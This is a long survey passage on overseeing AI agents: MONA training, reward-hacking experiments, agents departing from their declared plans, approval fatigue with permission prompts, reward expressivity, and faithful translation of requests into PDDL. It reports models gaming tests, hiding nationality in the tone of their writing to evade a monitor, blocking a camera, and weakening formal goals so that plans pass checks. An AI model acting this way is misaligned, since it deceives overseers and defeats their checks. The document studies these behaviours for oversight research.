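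Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control only the immediate state and the reward and approval that come with it, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. A MONA agent can therefore still benefit from making a bad action look good to the overseer.

### What the tests found

In each environment, both methods received the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

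In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a program. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the agent earned less reward but did better on hidden, good-quality tests. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, but coding agents also game tests in practice.

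In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly without triggering the monitor. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply. The change did not affect the MONA agent, which stayed near 70%, about the best possible without using nationality.

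The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone. They suspect earlier training had made the model less likely to mention nationality.

In Camera Dropbox, which allowed longer sequences of actions, the MONA agent left the camera alone, while agents that counted rewards further ahead learned to block it. Random errors in the approval made the MONA agent less reliable at the task. Letting it count a few more steps of reward often restored its performance without causing it to hack, even when the errors were large. But a longer horizon doesn't always help. In a small problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

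A fourth environment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't keep it up, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA would prevent it.

### What approval may depend on, and what it costs

MONA loses its protection if the overseer bases approval on an action's actual results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each rewritten application according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The agent learned to slant the tone to influence that copy, and the hack returned. In the extreme case, where the overseer waits for the final result and adds up the rewards, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. The safest option is for overseers to approve only actions that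 would help them finish the task themselves, but this is very restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer a middle option, where the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.

In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader asked whether judging actions one at a time would produce actions that please the overseer but accomplish little. Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click.

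The larger cost is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as "Move 37", that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. It can still do better than copying an expert. If the approval equals the reward that an expert policy π would go on to collect, then under perfect optimisation

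V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s

The agent does at least as well as the expert from any starting point. Because MONA would probably reduce performance, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025. They meant it for later systems whose bad behaviour people can no longer detect.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming environment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. MONA does not guarantee that an agent has no long-term aims either, since a model might acquire them from something other than the reward.

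### Later tests

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original results and tried replacing exact approval with approval from a trained model.

| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use data that the original team released, so they confirm the published comparison but don't add a new training run. The third row is Heath's own experiment, which provides little evidence about safety because the agent rarely managed the task and so had few chances to cheat. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Nobody has yet shown that MONA works well with the kind of imperfect, learned overseer a real system would need.

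The evidence on single-step hacks is clearer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained chatbots one reply at a time against a reward model, a model that scores replies. The scores kept rising after performance on a separate benchmark had begun to fall. Training on whole conversations had the same problem, and the chatbots learned some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. Training on one reply at a time therefore doesn't help if a single reply can easily fool the reward model. Chatbots trained this way are also known to improve the next reply in ways that make the conversation as a whole worse.

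### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

Before MONA, researchers had compared rewards for steps with rewards for results in mathematical reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues proposed scoring each step of a solution, which is called process supervision, and Lightman and colleagues developed the idea in 2023. MONA goes beyond process supervision, under which ordinary reinforcement learning can still give an early step credit for later rewards. The agent can then learn steps that look good but also set up a hack. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments received step-by-step rewards and still hacked.

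Developers have since relied more on results. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), training with verifiable rewards became standard after the release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. A program assigns these rewards by checking the outcome, such as a final answer. Scores for individual steps now often supplement the outcome reward, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every added component gives the agent something new to exploit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes audits of training runs that removed the reward from confirmed hacks, which stayed below 2% of runs, but this remedy works only on hacks that the auditors can recognise.

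### Whether agents follow their declared plans

Judging every action takes a lot of a person's time. The agent could instead declare a plan for a person to approve all at once, but then it has to keep to that plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether three language models did so. Each model wrote a plan and then worked in the usual loop of choosing an action and observing the result, with the plan available as text. A rule-based program compared the plan with the actions and passed a run if the agent carried out every step the program could score, in the declared order. Extra actions in between were allowed.

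| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated physical tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The agents were least likely to follow long plans. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but no more than about 1% of plans with eight to ten.

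The exact percentages are uncertain because the program's agreement with two human annotators was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35). Departing from a plan can also be sensible when the agent learns something new. Even so, a person who approved one of these plans would often have approved something other than what the agent did.

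Oota and colleagues then had software enforce the structure of the plan, for example by giving the model one subgoal at a time. With the best type of plan for each benchmark, DeepSeek-V4's success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The ALFWorld figure overstates the benefit of enforcement, because that type of plan lets the agent try several candidates and keep the best result. A type without this advantage reached 84%. On Mind2Web, the best enforced plans did no better than having no plan (5.7% and 5.8%). These results favour engines, at least for keeping an agent to a plan that someone has approved. But a language model still chose the individual actions within each step, and the approved plan didn't list those.

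### How carefully people review permission requests

The most direct way to judge actions one at a time is for the agent to ask for approval before each one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

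Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that the problem is serious. Users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, which replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have cared less about damage because they weren't working on their own projects, but many ordinary users also avoid reviewing requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

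Users are more critical of plans, and reject 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. Some users may just want a different approach, so the rejections don't show that they would notice a dangerous step. But the rejections suggest that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of single commands, which counts somewhat against the view that people judge single actions best.

Approval fatigue is less of a problem for Christiano's agent and for MONA, because neither needs a person to approve every action while the agent works. Both still need reliable judgements to learn from, and people judge less reliably when they are tired.

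In response, Anthropic kept judging individual actions but gave most of the work to a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance didn't decline over a session. In a separate test with attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the improved classifier missed 7%. The classifier became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, though Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

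## The case that goals and behaviour are two ways of writing the same thing

Anyone can rewrite a list of actions as a goal. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that repairs a machine by a fixed procedure. In their notation, the procedure becomes the goal of taking action a₁ and reaching state s₁, then taking action a₂ and reaching state s₂, and so on. This goal is declarative in form, but it already lists the actions, so an engine has nothing left to work out. If goals and behaviour translate into each other this easily, the format of an agent's output may make little difference, although supporters of stating goals and supporters of judging actions both assume that it matters.

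Reinforcement learning researchers have studied translations between goals and behaviour for decades, because they can specify a task through either a reward or a policy. A translation always exists if the reward can be as complicated as necessary. The translation can fail or lose information if the reward has to be simple or has to work in a new environment.

### Every behaviour maximises something

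Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows how to turn any policy into something to maximise. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action. Then define a utility, which here plays the part of a reward:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to each step that follows a given policy and less to any other step. An agent that always follows the policy maximises that function. For example, an agent that spends all day compressing an archive and unpacking it again achieves nothing, but it maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to each of those steps in order.

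Shah's argument was about whether very capable AI systems would pursue goals, not about output formats. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as though they were maximising the average value of some utility function. Some people concluded that very capable AI systems would be goal-directed, and therefore dangerous if the goal were even slightly wrong. Shah replied that maximising some utility function is no evidence of pursuing a goal, since the agent with the archive does it too. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered that a behaviour can fit some utility function and still be unlikely, and that the demand for consistency does push agents towards goals. Another reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts the construction as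 technically sound but argues that when it makes sense to model something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will also look goal-directed.

For output formats, the weakness of Shah's construction is that nobody can write down the utility without already knowing what the agent would do after every possible history, and the result is no shorter than the policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection to defining goals by behaviour, which is that computation can then only carry out the policy or restate it. Usually the hard part is working out the behaviour from the goal. The rules of chess and the aim of checkmate determine the best moves in every position, but nobody can find those moves just by reading the rules.

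### Why the reward might be the better description

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer a reward from observed behaviour. They did so because they considered the reward, rather than the policy, to be "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

A reward is succinct if it takes less space to write than the policy. In one of Ng and Russell's examples, only one state has a reward, while a policy must name an action for every state. In the full-disk example, four possible deletions give 16 states for a policy to cover. Twenty would give more than a million, but the goal "at least 50 GB free" would still fit on one line. Some tasks have no such short description. According to The Gradient, a hand-written reward for driving would have to list every behaviour that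 matters, from stopping at red lights to avoiding pedestrians, and give each a weight.

A description is robust if it stays correct when conditions change a little. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid where an agent gains 1 point at a flag and loses 1 in a fire. The floor is slippery, so 35% of the time the agent slides to one side of the direction it chose. Next to the fire, the most cautious policies choose a direction that can't send the agent into the fire, and rely on slipping to get any further. If someone dried the floor, an agent following the old policy would be stuck there. The reward would still be correct, and the agent could use it to work out a new policy.

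A reward function learned in one place can still be useful in another. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe an experiment by Kolter, Abbeel and Ng with a four-legged robot. The researchers labelled about 20 good foot placements on a fairly simple board, and an algorithm inferred the weights of a reward function from them. They then gave the software a height map of different terrain, where the original sequence of footsteps would have been no use, and it used the same weights to look for a way across.

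### What behaviour leaves open

These advantages depend on having the right reward, but many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among rewards, such as preferring the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

A wrong choice of reward may not show until the setting changes. Suppose a robot faces two doors, with its charging dock behind the right-hand door and a cupboard behind the left. Its designer intends a *docking reward*, which gives 1 point for docking. An observer watching the robot infers a *door reward*, which gives 5 points for using the right-hand door and takes away 4 for docking. Both rewards total 1 for the dock and 0 for the cupboard, so the robot behaves the same under either. If someone then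 swaps the two rooms, the robot still docks under the docking reward, by going left, but under the door reward it goes right into the cupboard, because that now earns 5 points and docking loses 4.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains such cases with a formula:

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r is the true reward, s′ is the state that action a leads to, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except at the two ends, so they don't change which policy is best. Setting Φ to 5 for the dock and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 1, gives the door reward. Once the doors lead somewhere else, the terms no longer cancel.

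This problem has no general solution. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how the observed agent behaves, an inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to remain accurate if actions have even slightly different effects or if the discount on later rewards changes. Observing behaviour in more than one setting helps. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward inferred from two experts in sufficiently different environments will carry over to any other environment. In the example, observing the robot once after the swap would be enough to choose between the two rewards.

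A reviewer who sees only an agent's commands has the same difficulty. Clearing the cache, deleting old logs and compressing the archive would suit someone who wants 50 GB free and the backup kept, but also someone who wants to tidy away old files, however little space that frees. On the next server, these two people might want quite different commands.

### Tasks that no simple reward can express

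Sometimes no suitable reward exists at all. Abel and colleagues looked at *Markov rewards*, which depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Alice can define the task in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all score higher than every other policy;
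- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, for instance to prefer reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps.

For each kind of task, they prove that there are cases that no Markov reward captures.

Their central example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it takes a different action in each state. Suppose an agent stores two copies of a file, each on disk 1 or disk 2. The administrator wants the copies on different disks so that one failure can't destroy both. The state records only whether the agent is storing the first copy or the second. A Markov reward then consists of four numbers: w and x for putting the first copy on disk 1 or disk 2, and y and z for doing the same with the second.

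| First copy | Second copy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk 1 | Disk 2 | w + z | Yes |
| Disk 2 | Disk 1 | x + y | Yes |
| Disk 1 | Disk 1 | w + y | No |
| Disk 2 | Disk 2 | x + z | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to w + x + y + z, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, so are the policies that put both copies on one disk. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks y and z by the same factor.

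The problem arises because the state doesn't record where the first copy went. If it did, a reward could favour choosing the other disk, and Bowling and colleagues report that Abel's group later used a repair of this kind. Using several rewards at once also works. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of rewards can capture any set of deterministic policies. Here, one reward could count the copies on disk 1 and another the copies on disk 2, with at least one copy required on each. A goal condition is simpler still, because "the copies are on different disks" is an ordinary test of an end-state that records both locations.

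Goal conditions also can't express some preferences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several notations and finds rankings of policies that Markov rewards can express but linear temporal logic can't, and vice versa. When nothing is random, a temporal-logic goal only sorts policies into those that pass and those that fail, so it can't put three policies in strict order. An administrator who thinks 60 GB is better than 50, and 50 better than 40, needs a reward or several goals ranked by preference.

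Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some sets had no matching reward, more often when the acceptable policies differed widely. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none, so Alice can discover the problem before she trains Bob. It compares the acceptable policies with the unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single action.

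One of their theorems qualifies Ng and Russell's claim about transfer. For some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will work in before she can write his reward, much as she would if she were writing his actions.

### What a person has to want for a reward to exist

The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, holds that maximising the expected total of a reward can represent everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a matching Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

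1. *Completeness*: the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: a preference for A over B survives if both are mixed with the same chance of C.
4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink or remove the difference between them, but can't enlarge or reverse it.

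The first four axioms already guarantee a reward that depends on the whole history. If u is the person's utility, the reward for a step t after history h is the amount that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

To calculate it, an agent may have to remember everything that has happened. The fifth axiom removes this burden, because utility then takes the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

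where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The two copies of the file violate the fifth axiom. Putting the first copy on disk 1 makes disk 2 the better place for the second, and putting it on disk 2 reverses the preference.

Sensible people can violate the other axioms too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals that involve values people can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. An administrator who wouldn't accept even the smallest risk to the backup in return for extra space violates continuity.

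Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on risk can violate independence when an agent must maximise one reward subject to a constraint on another. Suppose an administrator wants as much free space as possible but allows at most a 1% risk of losing the backup. Option A frees 20 GB at no risk. Option B frees 60 GB at a 2% risk, which is over the limit, so the administrator prefers A. Now let a coin decide whether the agent carries out the chosen option or does nothing. Option A then frees 10 GB on average at no risk, and B frees 30 GB on average at a 1% risk. B is now within the limit, so the administrator prefers it. The guaranteed-safety proposals described earlier set such a limit, ε, on the chance of a violation. If the agent must also do as well as it can within that limit, a single Markov reward can't always replace the specification.

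Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies are equally good if they always produce the same histories. This rules out another of Abel's examples, in which an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. An overseer may not want to make that assumption, because they may care whether an agent would stop if asked, even if nobody ever asks.

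### Recovering a world model from behaviour

An engine needs a world model to turn a goal into a plan. Extracting one from a capable agent would make it easier to translate the agent's goals into behaviour and check them. Richens and colleagues prove that this extraction is possible in principle. Their method gives the agent a series of either-or goals and uses its choices to estimate what it expects to happen.

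For example, suppose a command sometimes fails. The agent must get either more than k successes in ten tries or at most k, and its first action commits it to one of these results. If it chooses "more than 6" when k is 6 but "at most 7" when k is 7, the command probably succeeds about 70% of the time. Repeating this test for every action in every state yields a world model.

The theorem limits the error in each estimated probability P̂:

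|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability, and n is the largest number of consecutive subgoals the agent can handle. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

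Rare events are harder to recover. If an event has a 1% chance, the error bound for n = 101 is about 1.5 percentage points, so the recovered model could leave the event out. An overseer would particularly want to know about a rare event that destroys the backup. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of a finite environment, which no agent on a real server can. It also shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

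Richens and colleagues prove that nothing comparable is possible for agents that pursue only immediate results. An agent can be perfect at such goals even if none of the environment's probabilities can be inferred from its choices. If an agent takes one approved step at a time and relies on its overseer to plan ahead, there may be no world model to recover from its behaviour.

Each of these conversions needs more than a reviewer usually has, which is one list of commands for one task. Recovering the full world model requires the agent's policy for many goals, and fully determining a reward requires its policy in several environments.

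### What still differs in practice

The format still matters to a person who has to work with an agent's output. Suppose the administrator of the full disk reads the output and decides to keep the old logs. If the output is a list of commands, they delete one line. The remaining two commands free 40 GB, and nothing in the list shows that this is too little. If it is a specification, they add `old_logs_exist` next to `backup_exists`, and the planner reports that no plan meets all the conditions, so they learn before anything runs that they have to give something up.

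Other changes are easier to make in the list. The administrator can have the archive compressed first by moving one line, whereas a goal would need an extra condition on the order of events. A goal in the style of Shah's utility, such as "the agent carries out these three commands", is declarative but no easier to amend than the commands themselves. A specification is easy to edit when it is short and leaves the steps unspecified.

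The same openness makes a goal easier to reuse. `free_space >= 50 GB` has a clear meaning on a server with different files, where the original commands might fail or delete the wrong thing. The constraints may not carry over as well, since the new server may hold something valuable that nobody has thought to protect.

The list is still easier to check for a single bad step, because a goal can permit `delete_backup` without mentioning it. With four possible actions, a reader can work out on paper which plans a goal permits, but on a real server they would need a planner and an accurate world model.

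## Does the formal goal match the request?

Suppose the administrator of the full disk asks an agent to free at least 50 GB and keep the backup. A language model translates this request into a formal goal, and the planner works only from that goal. If the model leaves out the backup, the planner can return a plan that meets the formal goal but deletes the backup. Declarative output therefore helps an overseer only if models usually translate requests faithfully or somebody notices when they don't.

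### From a request to a plan

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, set the pattern that most later systems follow:

1. A person describes the task in English.
2. A language model (GPT-4 in the original) writes a problem file in PDDL, with the objects, the initial state and the goal.
3. A planner, Fast Downward, reads this file together with a domain file, which describes the possible actions, and searches for a plan.
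4. The language model puts the plan back into English.

Later systems add a validator, usually VAL, which replays the plan from the initial state to check that every action is possible and that the goal holds at the end.

In the original system, an expert writes the domain file once for each kind of task, and the model receives one worked example of a problem file. The method solved 90% of the Blocksworld problems with this example, while GPT-4 planning by itself solved 30%. Without the example, the method solved no problems in any of the seven test domains.

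For the disk, the domain file would describe the four deletions and their effects. The problem file would record that no space is free and that the backup exists, and would then give the goal:

`(:goal (and (>= (free_space) 50) (backup_exists)))`

PDDL puts each operator before the things it applies to, so this means that free space is at least 50 and the backup exists. (Quantities like this need PDDL 2.1, an extension that not every planner supports.) But the model might write this instead:

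`(:goal (>= (free_space) 50))`

The shortest plan is then to delete the backup, and VAL accepts this plan because VAL checks it against the same file. The model could also record that 50 GB is already free, and then a plan with no actions would succeed.

Planners tend to expose translation errors that make a problem impossible to solve, but usually not those that make it easier. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 described a puzzle with five blocks but used a fact name that wasn't in the domain file and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. The planner can't read the unknown name, and the rules don't let the robot arm pick up a block with no recorded location, so either mistake stops the planner.

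### Solvable files that describe the wrong problem

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models of the time made the second kind of error. Of the problem files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid PDDL and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

Grading the files took care because many different files can describe the same problem. In a world with only two blocks, the goal "a is on b" means the same as "a is on b, and b is on the table", since b can't be anywhere else. The grading program represents each file as a network of objects and facts. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is, then checks whether the objects in the two files can be paired so that the networks match. If the request is for a tower of any three blocks, the program accepts any three. The program needs a correct file for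 comparison, so it can grade a benchmark but can't check a file written for a user's new request.

### Training a model to write solvable problems

A developer who has no correct files could train a model by running a planner on each file the model writes and rewarding the model when the planner finds a plan. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, explain that this can go wrong because every file the planner solves earns the same reward. The weakened disk goal therefore earns as much as the full one. If, for example, the model produces a solvable file in 60% of its attempts at the full goal and 90% of its attempts at the weakened one, training will push it towards the weakened goal. In their setup the model also writes the domain file, so it could omit the fact that deleting the backup destroys it.

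The researchers measured faithfulness by comparing each solved problem with a reference version not used in training. A file passed if it preserved the goal, the objects and their types, and the effects of the actions. The check on effects included replaying the plan under the correct rules.

Their own method gives one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, three roles. An Actor writes the files, a Judge predicts whether the planner will solve them, and an Editor uses the planner's error messages to repair failures, up to five times. The Actor receives a reward for solvable files plus a bonus that depends on the Judge's score. The table gives averages over four domains. The drift rate, in the last column, is the share of solved problems that were unfaithful. The untrained versions use the same small model.

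| Version | Solved | Solved faithfully | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, up to six tries | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, with repairs from error messages | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Trained on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Full method without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

The model trained on solver success alone solved five percentage points more of the problems than the untrained model with six tries, but it solved slightly fewer faithfully, so a developer who checked only the solve rate would have missed the decline. More than a third of its solutions were to the wrong problem, most often because it had weakened the goal (38% of these cases).

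The full method did far better, though it isn't clear why. The Judge learned only from whether the planner succeeded, so its training labels contained no information about faithfulness. Yet it gave faithful files an average score of 0.76, and unfaithful files that the planner solved 0.48. Zhang and colleagues suggest that because the three roles share most of their parameters, the Actor has less room to learn shortcuts that the other roles don't support. Their proof of this depends on strong assumptions about the directions in which training pushes the model. Their proof linking the Judge's score to correctness assumes that solver success and correctness rarely disagree, which is what is in doubt. Two of their results are also hard to reconcile. On a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, the Actor and Editor solved nothing without the Judge in one analysis, but in another the method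 without the Judge solved 13% faithfully.

The remaining drift was also of a different kind. Errors in the rules for actions made up 47% of it, and weakened goals only 19%. A reviewer who read just the goal would miss most of these errors.

### Accepted problems in newer models

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* tests a longer chain of checks, with a correct domain file supplied. A problem file must be valid PDDL and use only the names and types that the domain file allows. A planner must then find a plan, and VAL must accept it. Finally, a critic (another language model call) compares the file with the English description. If any check fails, the model receives the feedback and tries again, up to twice. The researchers call a file that passes every check an operational success, then compare it with a reference file that the checks never used.

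The first figure in each table cell is the share of files that passed every check, and the second is the share that matched the reference. The model saw one worked example in each case, and each cell covers 56 to 60 problems.

| Problems | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58% / 42% | 98% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| AutoPlanBench, domains with a test of meaning | 75% / 71% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
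| AutoPlanBench, other domains | 48% / 65% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 67% |
| Problems with time or quantities | 73% / 7% | 97% / 13% | 100% / 22% |

In the first two rows, a file counts as a match if it describes the same problem, according to Zuo and colleagues' test. That test doesn't cover the other domains, so the last two rows use a stricter comparison, which requires the objects, initial facts, goal and anything to be minimised to match the reference, apart from names. A faithful file can fail the stricter comparison. When Opus 4.7 translated the Planetarium problems without a worked example, every file had the right meaning, but only 77% passed it.

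The first two rows show how much models have improved since GPT-4o, which got about a quarter of such problems right. Newer models produce almost as many correct files as solvable ones, at least for classical problems with clear descriptions. Still, without a worked example, four of GPT-5.5's 59 Planetarium files described a different problem from the reference, even though all 59 passed every check, including the critic.

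The last row is harder to interpret. Some of the mismatches are probably harmless, but the researchers also found real errors, such as missing starting quantities. In one case, the task was for a planetary rover to collect a soil sample with as few recharges as possible. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a goal for collecting the sample but left out the requirement to minimize recharges. The planner found a plan and the critic accepted the file. Similarly, if an administrator asks for 50 GB "with as little disruption as possible", the formal goal could omit the requirement to minimize disruption.

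These descriptions are also easier to translate than most requests. A program generated the AutoPlanBench descriptions from the reference files, so each English sentence corresponds closely to a formal fact.

### Requests that have no formal goal

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) used less tidy requests in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They collected 90 goals from employees of their company, Filuta AI, including many for testing video games. More than half came from people who had never written PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files. The models only had to write the goal, because a program can read the initial state directly from a game.

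Half of the requests had no correct translation, because the domain file lacked the necessary facts, the request was ambiguous, or PDDL goals can't express that kind of condition. The right response to these was to say so. Six models from 2025 were correct on 92% to 96% of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best and GPT-4.1 worst, but their scores differed by only a few answers out of 90.

The models still wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 requests that could not be expressed as one. An overseer should especially worry about these errors, because the planner then solves an incomplete goal and nobody learns that part of the request is missing. For example, one of the 45 requests was to destroy an enemy's base within 30 minutes. If a model drops the time limit, what remains is a valid goal. Such errors were frequent until the prompt listed reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, so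 the error rate depends heavily on how a developer sets up the translation.

Even for requests that can be expressed as formal goals, whether the goal matches the request depends heavily on what counts as correct. One request was to collect 40,000 resources "as fast as possible". The prompt asked only for a goal clause, which can require 40,000 resources but not speed. Whether the speed requirement is lost depends on whether the planner prefers faster plans.

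### Repairing the file until it works

Error messages from planners help models fix their files, as the second row of the earlier table shows. But a quarter of the solved problems in that row were still unfaithful, because the messages only cover whether the file works, not whether it matches the request.

In an example from *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, a model describes a delivery problem but omits a road between two places, so the truck can't move. The planner's output reveals the missing connection, and the model adds it. This is a good repair if the request mentioned the road. But if no such road exists, the model should report that the delivery is impossible, and a model that keeps revising until the planner succeeds may invent a road instead. The benchmark can't measure how often that happens, because its test set contains only solvable problems.

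Repair could also undo one of the main advantages of a specification, which is that the planner reports conflicting conditions before anything runs. If the administrator asks to keep both the backup and the old logs and the planner reports a conflict, a repair loop could treat the conflict as a fault in the file and remove one of the conditions. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 21 specialised repair agents that stops as soon as VAL accepts a plan for the current files. One agent trims the initial state to make the search smaller, and others can rewrite the rules. Designers could reduce the risk by forbidding changes to the goal once a person has approved it, but changing the initial state or the rules can weaken a task just as much.

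### Adding a critic

A critic reads the request as well as the file, so it can notice a missing condition that a planner can't. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* checked how reliable this was by manually reviewing 24 of the GPT-4.1-mini critic's decisions.

| | Faithful file | Unfaithful file |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

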